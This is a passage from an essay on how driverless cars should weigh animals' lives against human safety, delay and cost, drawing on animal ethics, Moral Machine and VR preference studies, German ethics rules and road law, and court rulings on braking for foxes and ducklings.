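In his view, calling an animal a pest suggests that it doesn't belong among us and makes killing it seem acceptable. *Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing* examines the separate question of whether killing pests is ever right, using consequentialism, virtue ethics, care ethics and several other frameworks. Even if a city may trap rats to prevent disease, that doesn't give a car a reason to run one over, because killing a single rat by chance on a road does almost nothing for public health.

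Someone who believes in equal consideration will object that two animals with the same capacity to suffer should not receive different protection because one of them lives with people. Donaldson and Kymlicka can answer that membership adds duties without removing anyone's basic rights, just as parents owe more to their own children but may not harm other people's. This answer works for veterinary care and legal representation. It is less convincing when the choice is between hitting a pet or a wild animal, because giving one extra protection then puts the other at greater risk.

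In *Zoopolis, intervention, and the state of nature*, Horta (2013) criticizes the limits Donaldson and Kymlicka place on intervening in nature. Horta thinks they wrongly assume that most wild animals have good lives there. This dispute has little bearing on whether a car should brake for an ocelot. A car that brakes is refraining from harming the animal, and both sides can approve of that even if they disagree about whether people should protect wild animals from hunger or predators.

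### Species and ecosystems

Animal ethicists have mostly written about pets and farm animals, and environmental ethicists about species and ecosystems. Sebo (2021) observes that both groups have therefore tended to neglect individual wild animals. A conservationist, for example, may care about a hedgehog's death mainly because of its effect on the hedgehog population.

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott gave this position its best-known defence. He built on the "land ethic" of the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who judged an action by whether it helps preserve the community of soils, waters, plants and animals. In a 1980 essay, Callicott argued that the good of this community determines how much its individual members are worth. If only 80 ocelots remained in an area, one fatal collision would remove more than 1 per cent of them, while the death of one dog would hardly affect the ecosystem. On this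 view, the car has a much stronger reason to brake for the ocelot than for the dog.

The same species can have a different value in different places. Brushtail possums are protected native animals in Australia, but many people in New Zealand see them as invaders that harm native forest. On a strict reading of Callicott's early view, a car in New Zealand has little reason to brake for a possum, and conservationists might even welcome the collision. Similar reasoning would apply to a roaming pet cat that hunts threatened birds.

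Regan called this thinking "environmental fascism" because it allows people to sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. It also seems to threaten people, who damage ecosystems more than possums do. Callicott later replied that the land ethic adds to older duties and does not replace them. People belong to families and societies as well as to nature, and their duties to family and society usually come first. Pets belong to a community that people and domestic animals have long shared. The revised theory no longer puts people at risk, and it gives the dog a claim too. But a designer still needs to know which community comes first when a dog and an ocelot are both on the road.

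Conservation ethics is more useful for planning routes and speeds than for individual braking decisions. Vehicles mostly kill common species, so a company might protect threatened ones better by slowing its cars on a few roads important to those species than by making the cars brake harder for every pigeon.

### Is a braking rule like a lifeboat?

Regan's lifeboat case is a poor model for traffic. Everyone in the boat shares a danger that none of them created, and the choice comes up once. On a road, the car creates the danger to the dog, and the company's rule will apply to thousands of encounters. Regan objected to laboratories because they force animals to run risks for others' benefit, and roads also expose animals to risks they would not otherwise face.

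Regan's complaint that people treat animals as mere resources fits experiments better than road accidents. Scientists use an animal's body to get a result, whereas a hedgehog's death on the road is a side effect of travel, and nobody gains from it. But a company that could cheaply avoid hitting hedgehogs and doesn't is treating their lives as if they had no value, which is hard to reconcile with respect.

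According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016), philosophers widely regard driving as a clear example of a risk that people are permitted to impose on others. If a theory implied that driving was wrong, most would take this as a reason to reject the theory.

One common justification for the risks of driving is that they are part of a fair exchange. People put one another at risk, but they can all travel, and the system benefits them overall. *Millions of animals die on roads* (Exposito, 2025) applies this reasoning to animals. A dog may benefit from riding in a car, but traffic endangers most wild animals without benefiting them. By the same reasoning, putting them at risk is unjustified.

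Exposito thinks that much of our driving may be unjustified, but he does not conclude that everyone must stop. A trip across a city to buy food, with few wild animals on the way, is probably acceptable, but driving to work through flocks of breeding house sparrows is probably not if there is a convenient alternative. He leaves the cases in between open.

The exchange argument also applies to who should bear the burden of protecting animals. Passengers and robotaxi companies benefit from traffic, so it seems fair for them to accept some delay and expense to reduce the danger to beings that don't. The driver behind benefits too and already accepts small risks from other people's braking. A 1 in 50 chance of death is far higher than road users normally accept from a single manoeuvre, so the argument supports braking in front of the motorcycle much less strongly.

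The number of encounters matters as well. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether a self-driving car decides on behalf of its user or of the designers and regulators who control many cars. An individual who faces a choice once may reasonably give extra weight to avoiding a small chance of disaster. Designers make a great many such choices, and Thoma argues that the only reasonable approach for them is to weigh outcomes strictly by their probabilities, because this almost certainly gives better results overall.

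If a fleet faced the original case a million times, braking would save about 800,000 dogs, injure about 1,000 people and kill about one. A death is very unlikely in a single encounter, but the company should expect one across the whole fleet. Someone who thinks no number of dogs is worth a human life could therefore accept one car braking once, but would have trouble accepting a rule that every car should brake in this situation.

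However, that person would also have trouble accepting many ordinary traffic policies. Cities let cars travel at 50 km/h instead of 40, even though the higher speed kills some people and its main benefit is saved time. A society that accepts a few deaths to save time needs a better reason for refusing to accept one human death to save 800,000 dogs. It could instead lower speeds, which would usually protect both people and dogs.

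### Where the theories agree and where they part

Almost every view gives the car a reason to brake for the dog when braking creates only a tiny risk to the driver behind. The case for waiting at the kerb is even stronger, because waiting a few more seconds while KitKat was under the taxi would have put nobody at risk, and none of these philosophers would treat a cat as debris. The exceptions are strict versions of two theories. One gives no reason to spare an animal that no person cares about, and the other gives no reason to spare an invasive animal that damages an ecosystem.

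Coghlan and Parker find that animal ethicists broadly agree that sentient animals matter for their own sake but differ on how much. At the end of his dispute with Regan, Singer wrote that their philosophical differences hardly mattered in a society that still accepted factory farms and animal experiments. Such differences probably hardly matter on roads either, as long as many companies have no stated policy for hedgehogs.

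The differences become important once a designer has to rank animals.

| View | Pets and wild animals | Numbers | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | Similar interests count equally, and an owner's grief counts too | Losses add up, including small losses to people | Counts only through effects on beings that can feel |
| Rights | Equal rights for all subjects-of-a-life | Count only between comparable harms | Gives no additional right |
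| Graded status | Mental capacities matter, not ownership | Losses can add up after weighting by status | Does not raise status |
| Duties from persons | Pets usually count for more because people love them | Matter as far as people care | Counts if people value the species |
| Membership | Everyone has basic rights, but pets are also members of society | Basic rights limit adding up | Does not count in itself |
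| Conservation | Wild animals often count for more | The survival of a population matters most | Counts heavily |

Suppose a car must hit either two stray dogs or one ocelot. Regan would probably spare the dogs, because each animal's death is a comparable harm and two deaths are worse than one. Singer would probably agree, unless the ocelot's death had large effects on other beings. Callicott's early view clearly favours the ocelot. A car will hardly ever face this choice, but a company faces a similar one when it decides whether to prioritise slowing its cars on streets full of strays or on the few roads that ocelots still cross.

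## Which animals people would spare

Since philosophers disagree about how to rank animals, a car company might ask the public instead. Researchers have done this mainly by asking about imaginary crashes. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and asked visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

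### How the Moral Machine worked

Visitors to the website got 13 dilemmas at a time. In each one, a car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of characters and spared another. The characters were 18 kinds of people, a dog and a cat. In two of the 13 dilemmas, one group was made up of one to five pets and the other of the same number of humans. The website varied other details at random, such as whether the car had to swerve to spare the pets, whether one group was inside the car and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

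This random variation let the researchers isolate the effect of species. They calculated the average marginal component effect, which is the share of cases in which players spared the humans minus the share in which they spared the pets, averaged over all the other details. If players spare the humans in 80 cases out of 100 and the pets in 20, the effect is 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60.

Species had the largest effect of the nine factors the team compared. Players spared the young over the old in about 75 cases out of 100, an effect of 0.49, so they must have spared humans over pets even more often.

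People's choices also depended on who the human was. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), which combines Moral Machine data with a new experiment, reports direct choices between a person and a dog. Depending on the details of the scene, 63 to 78 per cent of people saved a criminal over a dog, and 79 to 90 per cent saved a homeless person.

Awad and colleagues also ranked the individual characters. The dog came just above the criminal, and the cat came last. In direct choices, though, most people saved the criminal over the dog. The results can differ because the ranking comes from dilemmas in which a single character could face up to five others of any kind. A lone character often loses to a larger group whoever it is, which shrinks the differences between characters. In these dilemmas, the chance that players spared a cat was only 0.16 lower than for an adult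 man or woman. Players may also choose other people over a criminal to punish him, which would lower his rank regardless of how they value dogs.

Visitors chose to take part, and about 70 per cent were men. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, sex, income and education, the strongest effects barely changed. But people who enjoy a game about fatal car crashes may differ from others of the same age and income in ways that reweighting can't correct.

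Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann repeated part of the experiment with 34 people in a laboratory (*Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, 2025). These participants also spared humans over pets, but this effect, relative to the variation between participants, was only about a fifth as large as the effect of sparing more characters over fewer. Either their average preference for humans was weaker, or they disagreed more about it.

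### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries by their players' answers and found three groups. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Players in the Southern group preferred sparing humans over pets much less strongly than players elsewhere did.

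The researchers measured each country against the average for all countries, so France or Brazil can score very low even if most of its players saved the humans over the pets. In the pooled data, splitting players by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion never produced two groups with opposite preferences.

A company that wanted to follow local opinion might still give pets more weight in Paris than in Tokyo. It would first have to find out how much more, and it couldn't get that number from the Moral Machine.

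### What a choice between certain deaths leaves out

When a player spares the human, we learn only that the player thinks the human's death is worse. Someone who values a dog's life at half a person's makes the same choice as someone who values it at a millionth. Larger groups of animals would narrow the range of possible values, but no group on the website had more than five members.

The table shows what different choices imply about the animal weight. The last two rows use the braking example from the discussion of ethics, in which braking has an 80 per cent chance of saving the dog. These rows count only the risk that a person dies.

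| Choice | What it implies about a dog's weight |
|---|---|
| Save one person over one dog | Below 1 |
| Save one person over five dogs | Below 0.2 |
| Save one person over 100 dogs | Below 0.01 |
| Don't brake when a motorcycle is close behind | Below 0.025 |
| Don't brake when a car is close behind | Below 0.00000125 |

Someone could therefore save one person over 100 dogs and still want the car to brake when only another car is behind. The Moral Machine can't distinguish this person from someone who gives humans absolute priority, for whom any reduction in human risk outweighs any harm to animals.

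Players also knew for certain what each character was and who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty is technologically unrealistic. A real car's software may be unsure whether a dark shape is a dog. A real car can also usually slow down, but the game had no option to brake a little harder, accept a dented bumper or make a passenger late.

Forcing people to choose can also create a preference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the forced choice explains why players seemed to want cars to treat human lives unequally, for example by killing the old before the young. When they changed the format, this apparent preference largely disappeared. Their criticism concerns differences between people, but it is also a reason to be cautious about ranking the dog above the cat. Some of the dilemmas could put a dog and a cat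 on opposite sides, but players could not answer that the car should treat them alike.

### A value-of-life scale

A year earlier, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) had tested choices that felt more like driving. Its 105 participants, mostly students or visitors to a philosophy conference, wore headsets that put them at the wheel of a car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane. The obstacles included people, animals and objects. Participants could not brake, and had either four seconds or one second to choose a lane with the arrow keys.

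When they had four seconds to decide, people usually spared humans over animals and animals over objects. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?*, they were also more likely to spare dogs than livestock or wild animals.

Sütfeld and colleagues proposed that a single value for each obstacle could predict such choices. Their model subtracts one obstacle's value from the other's and converts the difference, x, into a probability:

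p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that people save the boy over the man about 65 per cent of the time, before adjusting for which lane the car starts in.

This model predicted 91.6 per cent of the four-second choices. A more complicated model, with a separate number for each pair of obstacles, did slightly worse, at 89.3 per cent, because it fitted chance patterns in the data. For example, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat. Circular rankings like this are not surprising, because with 909 trials and 153 possible pairs, each pair came up only about six times.

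The evidence for ranking animal species is weaker than the newspaper's summary suggests. The dog had the highest value of any animal, but a simpler model that gave all animals the same value predicted 91.2 per cent of choices, almost as many as the full model. The researchers rejected their hypothesis that distinctions within each category would matter, though they thought a larger study might support it. The dog was the only common pet among the animals, so the experiment can't show whether people favour dogs in particular or pets in general.

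A bigger problem with using these values in a car is that they measure how consistently people choose to spare one obstacle over another, not how much more they value it. If everybody saves the man over the dog, the gap between the two values becomes very large, even if everybody thinks that two dogs are worth a man. When participants had only one second to decide, the range of values shrank by half. This is more likely to reflect mistakes than a change in how much participants valued dogs relative to people, since they hit the only obstacle on an otherwise empty road in 12 per cent of such trials, up from 2.8 per cent when they had more time.

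Sütfeld and colleagues suggest adding the probability of injury to their model, which would bring it closer to ordinary driving decisions. In comments to The Christian Science Monitor, Sütfeld asked whether strict priority for people would forbid a car to avoid a dog if doing so carried the slightest chance of mildly injuring a person. He thought that categorical rules often fail in such cases. But his participants never faced such a case, so designers can't learn from their answers how large a risk the participants would accept.

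### Larger numbers and younger judges

Experiments with larger groups of animals are more informative about weights. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* summarises research by Wilks and colleagues in which American children aged five to nine were as likely to save dogs and pigs as humans. Adults would save one person over 100 pigs. Researchers in Poland have since replicated the finding.

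An adult who makes that choice gives a pig a weight below 0.01. If they give a dog the same weight, the car should not brake for a dog when the motorcycle in the table is behind it, because braking then requires a weight of at least 0.025. The choice doesn't settle whether the car should brake when another car is behind it. A weight of 0.005 would be 4,000 times as high as braking then requires, but the adult's weight could also be too low.

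The difference between children and adults suggests that people at least partly learn to put humans first. But growing up doesn't lower concern for every non-human thing. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, a study of children's concern for 24 kinds of people, animals and things, older children cared less about cats than younger children did, but more about trees.

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* concludes that most people rank humans first simply for being human, though it does not completely rule out other explanations. Kagan justifies a hierarchy by humans' more complex minds, but the paper reviews evidence that this is not why adults put humans first. People gave humans greater moral protection even when the animal had higher mental capacities, and even when the human could no longer suffer.

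The basis for people's rankings matters to a designer who wants to extend public opinion to animals that no survey covers. If people ranked animals by mental capacities, the designer could look up what is known about those of hedgehogs, for example, and estimate where the public would rank them. If species membership matters in itself, that method may fail.

Awad and colleagues did not vary the relationship between players and characters, so no player had to choose between a stranger and their own dog. Many owners would presumably want extra protection for their own pets, but a robotaxi can't easily offer it because it lacks information about who owns which dog.

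### Delay, cost and small risks

No published survey appears to measure how much delay, expense or passenger risk people would accept to protect animals from driverless cars. Suppose a company adds five seconds to every pick-up so that its cars can check underneath, and this saves one cat per 10,000 pick-ups. Passengers give up about 14 hours in total for each cat saved. Researchers could ask people whether that is worth it, and the answers would be more useful to Waymo than more responses to scenarios about failed brakes.

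Drivers provide some indirect evidence. Faunalytics' *Highway-related Wildlife Mortality Study* summarises a survey in which 96 per cent of respondents said they take extra care where wildlife may be present, and 86 per cent of those said they slow down. This suggests that about 83 per cent accept some delay, at least in theory. In the Wyoming experiment, however, drivers barely slowed for a lower night-time limit meant to protect deer. People may overstate how careful they are, or they may slow down only when they think an animal is near.

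Other researchers have begun to study minor driving decisions, but not yet ones involving animals. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* describes a 2025 study in which 274 people with advanced philosophy degrees judged acts such as driving slightly too fast or not stopping fully at a stop sign. Researchers varied the driver's character, whether the driver followed the rules and what happened afterwards. All three affected the judgements, and participants reached similar conclusions whichever ethical theory they favoured.

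The same method could test whether people blame a car less for hitting a cat if the car had already slowed down. The agreement between philosophers is encouraging, but it might not hold if some of the scenarios involved animals, because philosophers with different theories disagree about animals' moral status.

### What the experts say

*‘That’s just weird’* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) reports interviews with 46 experts, 33 of whom had directly helped to develop driverless cars. The questions were about cars that kill people, and the experts mentioned animals only as a comparison. One likened a car that kills someone to a lion, because we don't think of either as following moral rules.

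Some of the experts' other answers also apply to animals. Sixteen thought that something outside the car, such as its designers, determines what it does in a fatal crash. Another pointed out that a company can change the behaviour of all its cars overnight with a software update, whereas retraining the drivers in an area might take 40 years. Such an update could make a whole fleet more careful around cats.

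One participant regretted that every car would make the same choice, since people in the same situation choose differently. Some human drivers brake for squirrels and some don't, but if a company's software ignores squirrels, every squirrel in the path of one of its cars is at risk.

In *All things equal*, an earlier paper on the same interviews, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly the experts held their views by presenting two dilemmas involving only people and then changing the details, for example by adding victims or making someone younger. Eight experts changed their minds in both dilemmas, eight in one, and 13 in neither. Another 11 wavered, and six gave no usable answer.

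These changes of mind suggest that many professionals have no settled rule to program, even for decisions about people. Some changes may still be sensible, because it can be reasonable to answer differently when more people are in danger.

### From opinion to rule

Awad and colleagues give a practical reason to consult the public. Even if ethicists agreed on a rule, it would achieve nothing if people refused to buy cars that followed it or tolerate them on the road. There is also a democratic reason to consult the public, because robotaxis use public streets and a company that decides in private how much weight to give animals is deciding for everyone who lives there.

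Most people would save a human over a pet when one of them must die, which agrees with an official German rule from 2017. The answers seem robust, since they barely depended on whether a dilemma came early or late in a Moral Machine session, and *How does the method change what we measure?* reports only minor differences between answers in virtual reality and answers to written questions.

*The Moral Machine experiment* did not recommend that cars simply follow these preferences. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive, yet three of its authors soon helped propose a voting system for ethical decisions. Researchers have since put similar dilemmas to language models and measured how closely the models' answers match people's, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

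The voting system estimates how much each feature of a crash matters to each participant, then averages the estimates. The car multiplies each available action's features by these averages, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticises this averaging for its effects on minorities. Suppose 60 per cent of people would protect dogs before birds, and 40 per cent feel equally strongly the other way. The average favours dogs, so every car always protects the dog and never follows the minority's preference.

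Averages also give extreme opinions a lot of influence. If 99 people give a dog a weight of 0.0001 and one person gives it a weight of 1, the average is about 0.01, a hundred times what nearly everyone chose. The median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is still 0.0001, but it would be the same if the last person had never answered. The final weight can therefore depend more on the method used to combine the answers than on the survey itself.

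*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the more basic objection that preferences are facts about people, and adding up such facts doesn't show what is right. A supporter of voting can answer that elections don't prove the winner right either, but still give the winner authority to decide. The paper's other point, that preferences may rest on prejudice, is harder to answer because a majority can share a prejudice.

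The most likely prejudice about animals is in favour of attractive or familiar species. In the drivers' survey, 96 per cent expressed concern for mammals such as deer and foxes, but only 55 per cent for snakes. *Pet Face* discusses the theory that people's attraction to some animals and aversion to others are partly innate. If so, a vote on snakes would mostly measure an aversion that is unrelated to whether being run over hurts a snake. The Moral Machine included only dogs and cats, so its results don't show how willing people are to spare rats or hedgehogs. These animals may need a rule more because they have no owners to complain.

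Animals can't vote. Young children can't either, but most have parents who vote with their interests in mind, and a pet's owner may do the same. Nobody does this for a rat, and the voters who decide how much its life counts are also the passengers who would have to wait for it. Even if everyone votes sincerely, the vote includes those who would be delayed but leaves out those who would be harmed.

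This is a reason to limit what the vote decides. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that some researchers favour a hybrid method that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. For animals, biologists could assess which species can suffer, and the public could decide how much delay and expense to accept on their behalf. Somebody would still have to turn the biologists' findings into weights, and a city could appoint a person to argue for the animals at that stage, which would help rats more than dogs.

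## What law and official guidance require

The official text that ranks animals most directly comes from a German commission, which the federal transport ministry appointed in 2016 to write ethical rules for driverless cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led its 14 members. They included lawyers, engineers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the German Automobile Club, but no one who held a post in biology or animal welfare.

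### Rule 7

BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. Rule 7 applies to dangerous situations that prove unavoidable despite every technical precaution. Human life then has top priority, and designers must, as far as the technology allows, program the car to "accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this prevents injury to a person.

The condition about precautions matters because rule 5 says designers must try to prevent critical situations, for example by fitting better brakes, limiting where the car operates and making it drive defensively. A company whose car passes a deer on the verge at full speed therefore can't easily rely on rule 7 if the deer steps out. Rule 7 doesn't apply to KitKat's death, because keeping the taxi parked would have injured nobody.

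The commission grouped animals with property in Rule 7 but distinguished them later in its report. There it wrote that animals' sentience makes them worthy of protection and gives people a duty to keep them from harm, although animals don't have the same status as people. If personal injury can be ruled out, protecting "highly developed" animals should always take priority over avoiding simple, calculable property damage. A car should therefore scratch its bumper to save a dog. The commission did not define "highly developed". The term presumably includes dogs and excludes snails, but it is unclear whether it includes toads.

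Most real decisions fall between rule 7 and this passage. In the earlier example, braking hard for a dog adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that the driver behind suffers a neck injury. Nobody can rule out an injury, but letting the dog die would almost never prevent one. Any change of speed carries some risk, so if "ruled out" meant zero risk, a vehicle could hardly ever damage its bumper to save an animal. The commission must have meant to allow some risk, but it didn't say how much.

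Other parts of the report support different readings. Rule 3 accepts some remaining risk if driverless cars make traffic safer overall, and a designer could argue that the same should hold when a car brakes for a dog. But the commission gave human life "unconditional priority" when harm is unavoidable, which suggests that even a small risk to human life should outweigh harm to the dog.

The commission had doubts about its ranking because damage to property can also hurt people, for example if a tanker spills oil or a city loses power. It adopted a general rule anyway because designers could build it with existing technology and it seemed likely to prevent the most accidents. The rules were recommendations, and the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them, according to Traffic Technology Today.

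### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

In 2021 Germany changed its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), contains the ranking that became part of section 1e. The car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If it can't avoid harming one of several "legal interests" (things the law protects, such as life, health and property), it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it has to endanger one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

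Neither this ranking nor the government's explanation of it mentions animals. The explanation cites rule 7 but repeats only the priority for human life. In it, the government also asks designers to consider the points the commission raised, so a lawyer could use that request to introduce the commission's passage on highly developed animals.

Section 1e is less strict than rule 7, because its top priority covers only human life, while rule 7 covers any personal injury. If a car must either injure a person's neck or kill a dog, rule 7 requires it to kill the dog. Under section 1e, designers have to weigh the two interests. They would almost certainly have to protect the person, since the German constitution gives people a right to physical integrity and animals have no comparable right. But the section does not explain how to weigh a small chance of injury against a dog's almost certain death.

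| The animal's life against | Rule 7 and the passage on animals | Section 1e |
|---|---|---|
| A person's life | The person comes first | The person comes first |
| A certain minor injury to a person | The person comes first | Depends on the importance of each interest |
| A very small risk of injury | Unclear | Unclear |
| A dented bumper | Highly developed animals come first | Depends on the importance of each interest |
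| A few seconds' delay | No specific rule | No specific rule |

### Braking for a fox

Section 1e also requires driverless cars to obey the traffic rules for driving. One of these rules forbids drivers from braking hard without a compelling reason when there is traffic behind them, and German courts have had to decide whether a small animal counts as one.

In AG Pfaffenhofen's *Verkehrsunfall nach Vollbremsung zum Schutz eines Fuchses* (2022), a Bavarian local court ruled against a woman who had braked to a standstill for a fox in April 2021. The car behind hit hers, and its insurer paid two-thirds of the roughly €9,100 she claimed. She sued for the rest. The court reasoned that the rule against braking hard without a compelling reason protects people and vehicles from rear-end crashes, so a compelling reason must involve protecting something at least as valuable. It ranked a car above a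 small animal. In its view, drivers may spare a small animal that poses no danger to them only if they can do so without making traffic less safe.

The facts also weakened her case. She said the fox never stepped onto the road, although a witness saw it run across and back. She also couldn't prove that the other driver had been too close, because she had refused to advance the money for an expert reconstruction. A driverless car's sensors could record the gap behind it, so such uncertainty should arise less often.

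The court ranked the car above the fox, which fits poorly with the ethics commission's view that highly developed animals come before ordinary property. The court compared the fox with the car itself, so the danger to people in a rear-end crash may not fully explain the ranking, although the second driver did hurt her hand. If a crash would damage only a bumper, the commission would probably protect the fox, but the court might not.

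In *BGE 115 IV 248* (1989), Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion on similar facts. A woman driving at about 60 km/h near Murten braked sharply for two animals, and the car behind hit hers. She thought they were foxes, while the other driver reported seeing only a mouse. A local judge fined her 60 francs, and a cantonal court upheld the fine because it thought neither foxes nor mice justified an emergency stop.

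The federal court overturned that decision. It held that the driver behind is mainly responsible for keeping a safe distance, and that Swiss law forbids only unnecessary sudden stops. It also reasoned that drivers who suddenly notice an obstacle naturally brake, can't be expected to check the mirror first, and may lose control from shock if they hit an animal. Although Swiss law still treated animals as things at the time, the court thought people had come to recognise them as living, feeling fellow creatures. It concluded that expecting a driver simply to drive on towards a vertebrate was incompatible with respect for animal life.

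The argument about human limits wouldn't apply to a driverless car, because its software continuously tracks the traffic behind and is never startled. The arguments about safe distances and respect for animals would still apply, and the car can match its braking to the gap behind it.

Austrian courts pay most attention to the animal's size. The country's supreme court first held in OGH (1978) that a driver must sometimes run over a small animal, in that case a cat, because an emergency stop could cause a rear-end crash. In 1979 it decided that a dog is not a small animal, so drivers may brake for one. It emphasised size again in a 1982 case about a squirrel. Size predicts reasonably well how much damage an animal can do to a car, but it is a poor guide to how much the animal can suffer. The court's distinction between cats and dogs also doesn't consistently follow size, since a chihuahua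 weighs less than most cats.

These decisions concern sudden, hard braking, while swerving raises separate questions about who pays for the damage. In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a driver who had swerved a hired car to avoid a fox had not necessarily been grossly negligent. The ruling may protect a startled driver from a large bill, but it does not show that a company may program its cars to swerve for foxes.

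### Stopping for ducks

The best-known conviction for stopping to help animals is the Canadian one mentioned earlier. In 2010 Emma Czornobaj stopped in the left lane of a Quebec highway and got out to help some ducklings. André Roy and his 16-year-old daughter Jessie died when their motorcycle hit her parked car. In 2014 a jury convicted her of criminal negligence and dangerous driving causing their deaths, and the judge sentenced her to 90 days in jail, which she could serve on weekends.

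The verdict depended on how far her conduct fell below that of a reasonable driver. She had left her car standing in a lane where other drivers expected fast-moving traffic, rather than braking by reflex. The jury didn't have to decide how much a duckling's life is worth, so the conviction doesn't show that braking for ducks is a crime. The case is more relevant to what a driverless car does after it has stopped. A car can usually wait safely at the kerb for an animal to move, but waiting in the fast lane of a motorway can kill people, so there the car should normally move on as soon as its path is clear.

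### Rules for approving driverless cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles under which driverless cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act's comparison with human drivers doesn't mention animals, so it doesn't settle whether a driverless car must slow down for a dog on an empty road. A regulator could expect it to, because a careful driver would, but a company could reply that "safety" means the safety of people. Courts in Bavaria and Switzerland also disagree about what a careful driver does when a fox appears and another car is close behind.

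In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, requires fully automated vehicles to avoid foreseeable collisions with other road users and with obstacles that suddenly appear. A dog that runs into the road would presumably count as an obstacle and have the same protection as a fallen crate. The regulation also forbids weighing human lives by personal characteristics, but this clause covers only choices between people.

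United Nations Regulation 157 prohibits systems that keep a car in its lane from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Hitting a deer at dusk in November can be both foreseeable and preventable. It is less clear whether an inspector would count running over a hedgehog as a collision.

In the United States, the federal standard for automatic emergency braking, adopted in 2024, uses tests with vehicles and pedestrian dummies, so a car that does not brake for dogs could still pass. California issues its own permits for driverless cars and requires companies to report collisions that injure people or damage property, so the report on the 2023 collision listed the dog under property damage.

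Tran and colleagues interviewed experts, who identified a regulatory gap for animals and called for flexible rules. One suggested technical standards, because organisations can update them faster than parliaments can change laws. A standard could, for example, require a test with a dummy dog without specifying how much a dog's life is worth.

### After the collision

Section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires British drivers to stop after an accident that injures cattle or a horse, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. They must then give their details to anyone with reasonable grounds to ask for them, or report the accident to the police. The list consists mostly of farm and working animals, whose loss costs an owner money. It leaves out wild animals and cats, so killing a cat does not by itself trigger the duty. In 2023 MPs debated a petition to add cats, but the government had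 no plans to change the law.

Under German criminal law, the offence of leaving the scene requires an accident that injures a person or causes more than trivial property damage, currently about €50 (Verkehrsjurist, 2025). Driving away after hitting somebody's pedigree cat could therefore be an offence. A hedgehog has no owner, so its death alone probably wouldn't be enough. Ownership matters less in Switzerland. *Verkehrsunfälle mit Wildtieren* (Bolliger and Richner, 2018) explains that drivers who hit a wild animal there have several legal duties even if the collision wasn't their fault.

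A driverless car can meet such duties only if it detects the impact. Hitting a cat may jolt the car no more than a pothole does, so the software needs to combine data on the jolt with camera footage from just before it. The car can then stop in a safe place, but a person has to find the owner, give the company's details or call a vet.

German law divides these tasks between the software and people. The car must follow the rules on driving, and its keeper, usually the company that runs it, must arrange for someone to follow the other rules. The bill allows the keeper to give this job to passengers, outside helpers or the "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every car continuously, but must contact the passengers immediately if a car puts itself into a safe state, such as stopping at the roadside. This rule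 would have helped the family whose robotaxi hit a dog in San Francisco in November 2025, provided that the software had recognised the bump as a reason to stop.

Enforcement also requires someone who can be held responsible. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

### Property, cruelty and protected species

The ethics commission pointed out that German law gives animals a separate status from things but still lets property rules apply to them. An owner can therefore claim damages for an injured dog. Courts may award more for treatment than the dog would cost to buy, especially if it has a good chance of recovering. But a stray has no owner to make such a claim.

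Insurance policies can also distinguish between wild animals. IWW explains that partial cover in Germany pays for accidents involving game animals listed in the federal hunting law, such as roe deer and wild boar. When a policyholder hit a reindeer in Norway, a Frankfurt court ruled that the policy didn't cover the accident because reindeer weren't on the list. The court based its decision on the contract's wording and did not assess the value of a reindeer's life.

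Cruelty laws mostly deal with people who harm animals intentionally or neglect animals in their care. In Germany, intentionally killing a vertebrate without reasonable cause is a crime, so a driver who hits a cat by accident doesn't commit it. The law is less clear about designers who program a car never to slow down for cats, because they know that some cats will die. A court might have to decide whether saving a few seconds is a reasonable cause.

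The European Union's Habitats Directive forbids the deliberate killing of listed animals such as otters and wildcats. The EU's Court of Justice has treated a killing as deliberate if the person at least accepted that it might happen. A driver who hits an otter with no warning that one might be there hasn't accepted that possibility. But if a company's records show that its cars kill otters at the same bridge every spring, and it doesn't slow or reroute them, a prosecutor could argue that the company accepted that more otters might die.

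### Does a legal ranking settle the moral question?

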